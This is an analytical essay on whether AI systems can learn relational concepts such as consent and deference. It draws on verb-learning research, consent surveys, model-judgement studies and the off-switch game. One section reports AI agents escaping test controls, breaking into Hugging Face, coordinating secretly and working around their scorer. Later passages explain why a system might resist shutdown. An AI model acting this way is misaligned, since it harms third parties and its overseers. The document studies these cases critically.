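Frames carry this information because they reflect the number and kind of participants a verb involves. Sneezing takes one participant, kicking takes two and giving takes three. Verbs of perceiving and thinking can take a clause, because people can see or think that something is the case. *Sources of Verb Meanings* (Gleitman, 1990) argued that children use these patterns to work out what verbs mean, a process known as syntactic bootstrapping.

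The process is most useful for pairs of verbs that describe one event from two sides. Whenever John gives Mary a ball, Mary receives a ball from John, so watching the event does not show which verb a speaker means. "Chase" and "flee" are similar. Fisher, Hall and colleagues (1994) argue in *When it is better to receive than to give* that cases where only one of the two verbs applies, such as people fleeing a city, are too rare to teach a child the difference.

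Fisher and colleagues showed short puppet videos to 54 children aged three and four and to 18 adults, and asked them what made-up verbs meant. In one video, a rabbit ran across the screen with a skunk behind it. Some viewers heard only "Look! Ziking!" Five of eight three-year-olds, seven of ten four-year-olds and five of six adults in this group took the verb to mean something like chasing, and nobody took it to mean fleeing. Others heard a sentence with the rabbit as its subject, like "The bunny is ziking the skunk". In that group, three of eight three-year-olds, four of ten four-year-olds and all six adults gave a meaning like fleeing. The groups were small, but sentences had a similar effect across most of the videos.

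Without a sentence to guide them, viewers mostly described what the more active participant did. They said that the rabbit was feeding the elephant, not that the elephant was eating. This bias matters for consent because "consent" describes an act from the side of the person it affects. Someone watching an operation sees a surgeon cutting, and nothing in the scene draws attention to the patient's permission, though text about operations often mentions it.

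In the video, the rabbit flees and the skunk chases it. Both descriptions are true, and a frame helps with "flee" only by showing which one the speaker has chosen. The clinic's assistant needs to know whether a particular patient consented, which a frame cannot show.

### Guessing verbs from silent video

*Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* (Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues, 1998) measured how much scenes and sentences each contribute to word learning. The participants were adults standing in for children, which ruled out immature concepts as a cause of failure. In the first experiment, 84 students watched silent videos of mothers playing with toddlers. A beep marked each time the mother had said the target word, and after six beeps the students gave a final guess. They identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Nobody identified "know", "think", "like", "love" or "say".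 Further analysis showed that the difference came from how easily people could picture a word's meaning, not from whether it was a noun or a verb.

In a later experiment, six groups of 20 students tried to identify 24 common verbs. Each group received different information about the same occasions when mothers had used the verbs.

| Information given to the students | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
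| Short silent video clips | 7.7% |
| Nouns from each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| Clips and nouns | 29% |
| Sentences with nonsense words in place of all nouns and verbs | 51.7% |
| Sentences with a nonsense word in place of the verb only | 75% |
| These last sentences, with the clips | 90.4% |

The fourth group did better than the third even though it saw no scenes and no real nouns or verbs. Its students identified verbs such as "see", "want", "know" and "think" 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the other verbs. Grammar therefore helped most with the mental verbs, which were the hardest to guess from watching. This favours a text-only learner of "consent", since consent depends heavily on what someone thinks and wants.

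But the students already knew these verbs. They had to match a nonsense word to a familiar concept, so the result does not show that sentence frames can supply a concept to a learner who lacks it. Frames also leave much of a verb's meaning undecided. As Gillette and colleagues point out, no "hot syntax" or "cold syntax" distinguishes "burn" from "freeze". Relational terms present the same problem. "She consented to his publishing the photograph" has the same frame as "She objected to his publishing the photograph", and "harm" shares its main frame with "help". A learner could tell from the frame that consent is something one person gives or does regarding another's act. To distinguish it from objection, the learner would need the surrounding text, which might report that she thanked him or sued him after he published the photograph.

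### What blind adults know about visual verbs

The research with children showed that a blind child can understand the basics of seeing. Bedny and colleagues examined how detailed such knowledge becomes. They asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar verbs were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant rated about 2,000 pairs, such as "to peek" and "to stare", over several weeks. A separate group of sighted people recruited online provided a standard of comparison.

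For verbs of seeing, the blind participants' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with those of the online group, and the sighted participants' at 0.84. For verbs about light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", the figures were 0.93 for the blind participants and 0.91 for the sighted ones. Both groups separated brief looks, such as peeking and glancing, from long ones, such as staring and gawking. They also arranged the light verbs by brightness and steadiness, so that "flash" was close to "blaze" in brightness and to "twinkle" in steadiness.

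Bedny and colleagues doubt that the blind participants were only reproducing which words occur together in other people's speech, for three reasons. Similarity ratings predict how people perform on other conceptual tasks, such as sorting things into categories. Blind people also define visual words sensibly and use them well in conversation. Finally, blind and sighted people use the same brain regions when they draw inferences from sentences about seeing. The last reason has no direct counterpart for language models, and the first two are weaker when applied to them, because a model might do well on those tasks in a different way than people do.

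Even with such detailed knowledge, a blind woman may not know whether the stranger opposite is staring at her unless a friend tells her.

### Language models and the features of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested what language models learn about words without having a body. They used about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 features. Seven features were not tied to a particular sense or movement, including how pleasant, exciting and easy to imagine the thing was. Six concerned the senses, including sight, touch and sensations inside the body, and five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the mouth. The researchers gave similar instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and collected their ratings four times.

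Xu and colleagues then compared how closely each model agreed with individual people and how closely people agreed with one another. Across four models and seven non-sensory features, the model's agreement was not detectably lower in 16 of 28 comparisons. This was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement. Those six sensory and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. The pattern hardly changed when Xu and colleagues controlled for whether the words were abstract or concrete.

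GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for the features most closely related to sight. This suggests training on images helped, but the two models also differ in other ways that OpenAI has not fully disclosed. All four models are now old, and further training may partly correct the weakness. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance on the sensory and motor features. Such training might bring out knowledge a model already has, or only teach it how people tend to answer.

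Research on newer models is also mixed. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. It found a large and consistent difference between people and 21 models, but also signs that Google's Gemma models represent bodily and social features internally. Qiu (2025) reports that human-like conceptual structure can emerge from predicting language alone, and that this structure resembles patterns in human judgements and brain activity. These claims can all be true if a model can organise concepts much as people do while missing some of what people associate with each one.

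The results are mildly encouraging for "consent" and "deference", because neither depends much on smell or leg movement. "Harm" is less clear, because many harms involve pain, and three of the four models that Xu and colleagues tested did worse than people on sensations inside the body. But none of the 18 features is relational. A model could rate "harm" as very unpleasant, just as people do, without taking account of who was harmed or how that person would otherwise have fared.

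### Where the comparison fails

The blind girl explored things with her hands, which gave her a counterpart to looking. Blind children also learn by moving around. *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child* (Landau, Spelke and Gleitman, 1984) reports that a blind two-year-old who had travelled certain paths between objects could then find new routes between them. A language model does not learn by trying things out during pretraining.

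The girl could also be corrected by the other person in the relation, who knew the answer. If she held a doll where her mother could not see it, her mother could say so, and the girl could move the doll and try again. When a model misjudges a patient's consent, a rater usually corrects it, rather than the patient.

The largest difference concerns relational terms themselves. A blind child lacks one sense, but she still has dealings with other people. Like the receptionist at the clinic, she agrees to things and refuses them. She gets hurt, and she hurts others and hears them complain. *Hard Words* (Gleitman, 2005) gives the example of "fair", which nobody can point to, but which every child with a sibling learns quickly and "in self-defense". A blind child learns "fair" this way too, so her success with "see" does not show that someone could learn "fair" or "consent" without ever being treated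 unfairly or asked for permission.

In one respect, though, the comparison overstates language models' disadvantage. Sighted people can see things that blind people cannot, but nobody can perceive another person's consent directly, so everyone has to learn about it partly from what people say. People also have experience of their own consent, which models may lack, but it is unclear whether this experience is necessary for the concept or just a quick way to acquire it. Colour provides some evidence that experience can help without being necessary. According to Bedny and colleagues, some blind adults judge the similarities between colours just as sighted people do, while others give very different answers.

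A very large amount of text might make up for the missing experience. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The blind girl's success cannot show whether text alone is enough, because she learned from far less language, and also from her hands, her mother and her own refusals.

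## Consent: judging described cases and respecting permission in action

Consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd writes that it turns "a trespass into a dinner party". A patient who agrees to an operation gives the surgeon permission to cut her, which he would otherwise have no right to do. Her consent does not make the operation wise or safe, and she may end up worse off even if the surgeon does exactly what she agreed to. She can give permission only for herself. When Alice tells her software agent to post a group photograph, she waives her own objection but not her friends'.

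### The decision and the message

Philosophers disagree about whether consent takes place in the mind, in communication or in both. Alexander holds that consent is a private waiver, but as Singh points out, this does not explain how one person's unspoken thought can give another person permission. The rival view holds that consent is a communicative act that gives permission to whoever receives it, much as a promise gives the other person a claim. This view has trouble with slips. A patient who means to tick "no" but ticks "yes" has sent the message without deciding to have the operation. A combined view, which requires both the decision and the message, handles this case, and it also implies that a surgeon may not start cutting a patient who has decided to agree but has not yet told anyone.

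Singh borrows Alexander's distinction between doing wrong and being to blame. A surgeon does wrong if he operates without the patient's actual consent, and he is to blame if he operates without believing that he has it. If a relative typed the "yes" in the clinic's record, a surgeon who reasonably relies on it wrongs the patient but is not to blame. A surgeon who operates despite believing the patient refused is to blame, even if the patient had agreed.

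Singh thinks the dispute arises because people confuse different standards for valid consent. He proposes conditions from the standpoints of the person who consents, the recipient, and a third party, such as the institution in which they both act, using three kinds of claim borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Objectively, consent is a social act that empowers the recipient, and it is valid if it is visible and free. Subjectively, it is an intention, and it is valid if the person is able to decide, pays attention and has true beliefs about the relevant facts. Practically, it must be justified in its social setting, so the rules must not forbid it and the recipient must not dominate or mislead the person.

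A "yes" can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose a patient freely signs a consent form because her surgeon has told her that her insurance will pay, when he knows it will not. Her consent meets the objective conditions but fails a subjective one, because she has a false belief, and a practical one, because the surgeon misled her.

This verdict assumes that the cost is a relevant fact. One of Singh's criteria is that the person's beliefs are "true and complete", but no patient knows everything about an operation. If she needs to know only the relevant facts, someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and the patient, the medical profession and the public may disagree.

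### What the public counts as consent

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers asked American adults to judge stories in which one person lies to get another to agree to something. The liar always knows that the other person would refuse if she knew the truth. Few legal scholars or philosophers would consider this valid consent. The deceived person both decides to agree and says so, so it doesn't matter for these stories whether consent is a decision or a message.

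In one story, Marvin is considering an operation on his ankle and would refuse it if he had to pay himself. His doctor knows that Marvin's insurance won't cover it but tells him that it will, and Marvin says yes. Ninety-seven people rated how much Marvin had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average rating was 67, and 35% of them gave 100, the most common answer.

Other stories produced even higher averages. The average was 82 for a man who let the police search his flat after they lied about what they were looking for, and 77 for a woman who slept with a man after he falsely told her he was unmarried. It was 73 both for a woman who joined a study after the researcher lied about its purpose and for a couple who bought a house after the seller denied that it had termites. When Sommers gave the five stories to a nationally representative sample of 252 people, most respondents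 again saw consent in each.

The respondents did not excuse the liars. They rated the married man 13 out of 100 for likeability and his behaviour 85 for wrongness, but still held that the woman had consented.

People seem to mean more by "consent" than saying yes, since they are less willing to call a "yes" consent when it was obtained by a threat than when it was obtained by a lie. Sommers had 111 people read about either a man who lied about being married or one who threatened to reveal a woman's embarrassing secret unless she slept with him. A pilot group had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Respondents explained that the deceived woman could have refused, whereas the threatened woman had no real choice. In a further experiment, agreement from a woman so drunk that she could hardly stand also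 scored well below agreement obtained by a lie.

Sommers also tested whether people gave moral weight to a "yes" obtained by deception. Sophia will be under anaesthetic for an operation, and her surgeon offers to fix her bunion at the same time. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version, he truthfully tells her that it won't, she refuses, and he does it anyway. In the other, he lies that it will, she agrees, and he does it. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. People also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment after the lie, with an average rating of 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2 after the refusal.

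So readers gave the deceived "yes" some weight. But 42 is below the middle of the scale, and 60% of those who read about the lie said that as jurors they would find the surgeon had committed battery. The finding that most people see consent after a lie therefore does not hold for every story, and Marvin's and Sophia's stories both involve a surgeon who lies about insurance.

### Lies about what matters and lies about the act

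Respondents did think some lies destroyed consent. In an experiment with 152 people, the average consent rating was 26 in a group that read about a woman who said yes to her boyfriend's identical twin, believing he was her boyfriend. It was 46 in a group that read about a man who lied about having HIV, and 79 in a group that read about a man who lied about being married.

The twin case rules out the explanation that people see consent whenever someone wholeheartedly wants to go ahead at the time. A lie about identity may count for more because identity matters more to the person deceived. Or people may think that her partner's identity is part of the nature of the act, while his marital status is incidental.

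To separate these explanations, Sommers wrote stories in which the fact that mattered more to the person was not part of the nature of the act. Each of 604 people read one version of one story. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants to help students learn. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything new. In the other, he says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears. In another story, Steve orders a toy to give to charity because he wants to earn reward points towards a trip to Europe. The salesperson either lies about whether the purchase earns points or says the order is for a bicycle when it is for a camera.

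People judged that Brett cared more about the students' learning than about which part of his body the professor examined, and that Steve cared more about the points than about the toy. Yet they saw more consent after the lies about the learning and the points than after the lies about the body part and the toy. The pattern did not differ detectably among the three stories. This suggests that people think a lie undermines consent more by changing what kind of thing the person agreed to than by defeating their purpose in agreeing.

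The common law similarly distinguishes fraud about the act itself from fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it. Critics say nobody has a principled way to draw the line, and the third story supports them. A tattoo artist promises Amber the Japanese word for "wisdom" and gives her the Chinese one. Sommers calls this a lie about the nature of the act. But one could as easily say that Amber got a tattoo of the word for wisdom, as agreed, and that the artist misled her about a detail.

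### Language models as survey respondents

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, gave the story about Steve to eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both versions of the story appeared in one session, a model's answers might shift to fit what the experimenter seemed to expect. Arbel therefore used a separate session for each judgement. Sessions keep no memory of one another, so he could treat them like subjects in an experiment.

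Arbel invented 202 people, with details such as age, income, politics and personality, and randomly assigned each to one version of the story. Every model answered as each of these people, rating from 1 to 7 whether there had been consent and how much the subject of the salesperson's lie had mattered to Steve. The table gives the models' averages and the human averages he used for comparison.

| | Lie about the points | Lie about the product |
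|---|---|---|
| Consent, people | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| Consent, models | 2.42 | 2.08 |
| Importance to Steve, people | 6.31 | 5.46 |
| Importance to Steve, models | 6.41 | 5.00 |

The models' averages differ in the same direction as people's on both questions. Seven of the eight models gave higher consent ratings after the lie about the points, and seven rated the points as mattering more to Steve. Arbel counted the two effects separately, so the seven models may not be the same in each case. If each model were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least seven matching the human direction on a given question would be 9/256, or about 0.035. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so they are not eight independent tests.

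Effect sizes match less well. The models' consent ratings changed only a third as much as people's, and their importance ratings changed more than one and a half times as much. In Arbel's replication of a study on negligence, the models responded, on average, nearly twice as strongly as people to how common a precaution was.

The levels differ even more. On a scale where 4 is neutral, people leaned towards saying that Steve had consented after the lie about the points, and slightly against it after the lie about the product. The models' averages were well below 4 in both cases. The models reproduced the human result by Arbel's criterion, which requires only that their ratings move in the same direction as people's. But models and people would often give different answers to the simple question of whether Steve had consented to the purchase. Arbel speculates that the training models receive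 after pretraining makes them more cautious about affirming consent.

### Consent, or how people talk about it

Arbel argues that the result should be the opposite under legal doctrine, because a lie that matters more to the victim should do more to undermine consent. He concludes that the models absorbed the pattern from how people talk about consent. But they could also have picked it up from legal texts, since a criminal-law textbook that Sommers quotes separates fraud about the act from fraud about a side issue. Whether the models understand consent remains an open question either way.

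The models may even have learned the result from the study. Sommers put a version of the paper online in April 2016, and the published article includes both versions of Steve's story and the finding. Arbel argues that memory would not help a model in his design, because no session has access to another session's score. But a model trained on the article could have learned that people see more consent after the lie about the points, and could raise its rating without seeing the other version. New stories with the same structure would avoid this problem.

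The effect does not depend on telling the models to imitate someone. Arbel also ran the experiment without invented people, and seven of the eight models again judged that there was more consent after the lie about the points. Role-play could otherwise have explained the effect, because a model that answers as a 61-year-old married homeowner is predicting her verdict, which someone could do well while thinking her wrong.

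Small changes in wording provide a stricter test. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of acts by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and in the altered version he does it "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 (strong disapproval) to 0.48 (close to neutral), while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. People probably assumed that the elder had agreed to the shave. If so, the one-letter change implied consent, and the model's rating does not reflect it.

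The model did catch some changes. When "broke the hand of a wounded combatant" became "took the hand", its rating moved by 1.35 points, slightly more than people's. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than the models Arbel tested, and newer models may catch most of these changes. But Schröder and colleagues report similar discrepancies for Centaur, a model that other researchers trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

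Models' answers can also change when the facts stay the same. Schröder and colleagues cite research in which changing a scenario's framing shifted models' moral judgements more than people's, and other work in which rephrasing the prompt produced inconsistent answers. In Arbel's experiment, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro each followed the human pattern in only one of the two conditions, either with the invented people or without them.

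A system that understands consent should judge a case differently when there are relevant changes in what the parties knew, wanted or said, but not when only the wording of the description changes. Arbel's experiment changes one such fact in one story. A stronger test would vary both facts and wording across many new stories, to see whether the ratings followed the facts. If they did, that would be good evidence that the system has the concept on an inferential-role account, but not on the view that having the concept requires having given or refused permission oneself.

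### Whose usage is the standard

Such a test also needs correct answers to compare the ratings with, and the public and the theorists disagree about what those answers are. Sommers argues against adopting the popular view as law because consent is meant to let people decide by their own priorities. That is why a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life. The popular view instead applies one list of essential facts to everyone. Brett cared about the students, but under the popular view, the part of his body the professor examined matters more. Members of the public also disagree with one another. Between an eighth and a half of the respondents rejected the majority view, depending on the story.

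Some legal theorists, such as Paul Robinson, favour keeping criminal law close to popular judgement, partly because people may not obey laws that seem unreasonable to them. Experts also disagree with each other. In 1888, a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had lured a woman onto a ship with a false offer of work. Two years later, another New York court decided that luring a man onto a ship with a false promise of wages was "a shabby trick, but not a crime".

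Burge's patient stopped believing he had arthritis in his thigh as soon as the doctor corrected him, which suggests that he had meant to use the word as doctors do. Sommers's respondents might not change their minds so easily if a lawyer told them that fraud invalidates consent, because several had explained in writing why the deceived person's choice was still her own. If they still thought so after the correction, they would be disagreeing with lawyers about what consent requires, and looking up the word's definition would not resolve the disagreement.

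The right standard depends on what the judgement is for. Arbel proposes that judges and regulators use models as a cheap check on what ordinary people think, and for that purpose the models should match popular usage, including any mistakes in it. The clinic's assistant, however, must establish whether a surgeon may operate. Sommers cites court decisions that allow a patient to sue for battery if a doctor obtained consent by fraud. An assistant that had learned the word "consent" from people's ratings of Marvin would clear him for surgery, so the models' tendency not to count agreement as consent after a lie is an advantage here.

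Arbel's third replication concerned a shop that told a customer there was no fee, then charged one disclosed only in the fine print. Lay people saw more consent to the fee than legally trained people did, and the models' average was about midway between the two groups. Asking the models to answer as particular people moved them closer to the lay view. A model's training text contains statutes, philosophy and popular opinion, and a prompt can draw its answers towards any of these. A clinic would have to specify which standard to use, or find out which one its assistant applies by default.

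### Agents in other people's systems

The survey stories state what the liar knew and what the deceived person wanted, so the reader only has to judge the facts. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, has to find out for itself whether someone has given permission and then act on what it finds.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, released in August, the models, acting as agents, got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four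 private collections of code (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

Hugging Face had not agreed to this. OpenAI had allowed the agents to attack the targets in its test, but that permission did not cover other systems, and OpenAI could not have consented on Hugging Face's behalf. Similarly, someone who agrees to a police search for particular items has not agreed to a search for anything else. The agents also used Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, but being able to log in did not mean they had permission to.

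*How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam, 2026) reports the findings of an independent investigation into the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Many agents had concluded that their assigned tasks were impossible and were looking for ways around the program that scored them. The activity against Hugging Face was not their initial aim.

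The most direct evidence about whether the agents recognised that permission was missing comes from their reasoning, some of which OpenAI made public. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* (2026) reports that the agents questioned several times whether their actions were authorised, but always put the task first. One agent wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." This agent had noticed that it was no longer doing its assigned task, which is different from recognising that Hugging Face had not agreed. Going beyond instructions doesn't always affect anyone else, and an agent could break into someone's system while following its instructions exactly. "Authorised" might also mean authorised by OpenAI, by Hugging Face or by both.

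The incident adds little to the dispute over whether such systems have the concept of consent. The agents raised the question of permission when it was relevant, but a sceptic who doubts that language models understand the words they produce would have the same doubt about this reasoning.

This evidence bears more on whether AI systems can apply the concept of consent, but it is incomplete, because an agent can question whether an action is authorised without concluding that it is unauthorised. Some agents may have thought that a security test with reduced safeguards permitted any attack that helped them finish. Others may have treated a request from a fellow agent as permission. According to Shivam, one agent issued hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents whose records were sampled had received work from it, directly or indirectly. An agent that relied on such an assignment would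 be like the surgeon who relies on a "yes" typed by a relative.

The incident is most informative about whether consent governs what the agents do. An agent can have a reason to stop without being sure that permission is missing. In the clinic example, a 10% chance that the patient had not agreed was enough to justify a delay, because operating without consent would be so bad. If an agent doubts that it may enter a company's system and enters without resolving that doubt, permission has too little influence on its behaviour, whatever it would have concluded on reflection.

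This inference assumes that the written doubts reflect the process that produced the actions. A model might instead write that an action could be unauthorised because such remarks are common in text about hacking, and the remark might not affect what it does next. In either case, the lack of permission did not prevent the break-in. About 500 of the agents that exchanged messages took no part in the activity against Hugging Face, but they may have been working on something else, so this is not evidence of restraint.

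The incident is also not evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to TechRadar, the test included tasks designed to be impossible, and the agents' messages made some of them more willing to take risks. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. A separate monitor that blocks an agent can protect a system's owner, but it does not make the agent respect the owner's refusal.

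As with the clinic's assistants, researchers could measure the influence of permission by varying it alone. In a simulated network, the owner of a neighbouring system could either allow or refuse the agents entry, and researchers could see whether the agents enter less often after a refusal. They could then give the same model a written account of what happened, in a new session, and ask whether the owner had agreed. A model that entered despite a refusal but answered correctly could apply the concept of consent to a described case without following it in its own actions. The existing evidence cannot establish this for any single model, because Arbel and OpenAI tested different ones.

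## Deference: the off-switch game and its limits

An AI system defers to its principals, the people it works for, when it lets their decision settle what happens because the decision is theirs. Consent concerns the people whom the system's actions affect. A system can defer perfectly and still wrong third parties, for example by breaking into another company's network when its principal tells it to.

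Suppose a clinic's manager is deciding whether to offer operations on Saturdays, and an assistant handles the bookings. If the manager says yes, but the assistant starts booking Saturdays because it had independently concluded that they were a good idea, it merely agrees with her. If it correctly predicts that she will say yes and starts booking before she has decided, it does what she would have wanted but does not defer. The octopus also substituted a prediction for someone's actual answer when it sent the "yes" that B would have sent. Obeying is closer to deferring, but it requires an instruction. Before the manager gives one, an assistant that follows every instruction might still open Saturdays on its own initiative, when deferring would mean leaving the decision to her.

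An assistant defers to its principal only if it would have acted differently had the principal decided otherwise. For example, an assistant that defers to its manager would have kept Saturdays free if she had said no. A single case in which she says yes cannot establish this, but researchers can test it by changing her decision and keeping everything else the same.

Passing that test is still not quite enough. The assistant might follow the manager's "no" only because it treats her opinion as evidence that Saturday operations would lose money. In Schauer's terms, she has then persuaded the assistant, and it has no reason to follow her once it has better evidence. In the best-known mathematical model of deference, the system also defers because it treats the human's choice as evidence.

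### Acting, switching off or waiting

A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would nevertheless leave its off switch enabled.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's objective is to maximise value for the human, but it can only assign probabilities to the possible values of U. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

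Suppose the human knows U and allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the probability-weighted average. A robot that does not wait must choose without knowing U, so the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0.

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0. Therefore

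E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are

acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switching off: 0

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting gains 4 over acting because the human stops the action in the cases where it would have done damage.

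Now suppose that the human judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The robot's best guess, that the action is good, is wrong 40% of the time, so the robot waits only if the human is wrong less often. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, waiting is better than acting only if e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will wait only for a human who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

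Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a large red off switch. In their model of human error, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait for the human's decision grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

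Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified was more likely to wait but produced less value, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the assistant has private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a woman wants an assistant program to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code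 has a value of 0. Running it has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always asks whether to run the code but cannot say which kind of code it is. The woman says no on version 1.0, because running it would be worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, because the average would be +2. The four combinations of code and version are equally likely, so the average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

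The assistant can do better by asking only when the code is modern and running legacy code without asking. The woman then says yes only on version 2.0, and the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that no other policy does as well. Under this policy, the assistant bypasses the woman half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and they both want the same result.

Garber and colleagues prove that a system can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Even so, giving the human more information can make the system defer less.

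A change to the file example illustrates this. If the woman does not know which version she has, her best response to an assistant that always asks is to approve every time, for an average of (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 0.5. No other policy does better, so the assistant loses nothing by always asking. Once she finds out her version, always asking is no longer the best policy. Her answer now carries information, so the assistant has a reason to save its question for the cases where the answer is most useful.

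The assistant could also tell her what kind of code it has. She would then approve only code that works on her computer, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, which is higher than 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But if it can communicate only some of its observations, adding communication sometimes makes it defer less.

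This matters for systems that process far more than their principals could read. Such a system has to choose what to report. If a manager approves a plan based on a misleading summary, she has not decided on the plan the system carries out. She is like a patient who agrees to an operation that nobody has properly described to her.

### Deference that ends when learning ends

A robot that is 60% sure of its judgement defers to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time. If it studies people until it is 99.9% sure, it defers only to someone who is wrong less than once in a thousand cases. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that a sufficiently capable system would stop deferring altogether.

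Suppose a system knows that people care about one of two things but not which. It can pursue a compromise with an expected value of 3, or it can let people shut it down, after which they pursue what they care about on their own and achieve a value of 6. If these are its only options, it accepts shutdown. But it might instead avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows what they care about, and then use its greater abilities to achieve a value of 9. The prospect of learning therefore gives it a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

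A designer might try to avoid this by making the system believe that it cannot learn about people's values from watching them. Arbital replies that this removes the reason for deferring. The system accepted shutdown because it expected people's choices to reflect what is valuable, and if they do, it can learn what is valuable by watching those choices.

Some people who favor designing AI systems to be uncertain about their goals don't consider this a failure. They argue that if the possibilities a system considers include people's true values, and it reasons well, it will resist shutdown only when it can expect to serve those values better by staying on. Others expect that no real system will ever finish learning what people value, so it will always have some reason to defer.

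Critics reply that people want an off switch because the designers may have left the true values out of those the AI considers possible. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. Asking people more questions would improve its choice of colour but wouldn't change its plan to make paperclips.

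Carey (2017) works out a case of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and recommends an action. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the system calculates the possible values of the risky action as 2 and 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the risky action is actually worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the overall expected value is negative.

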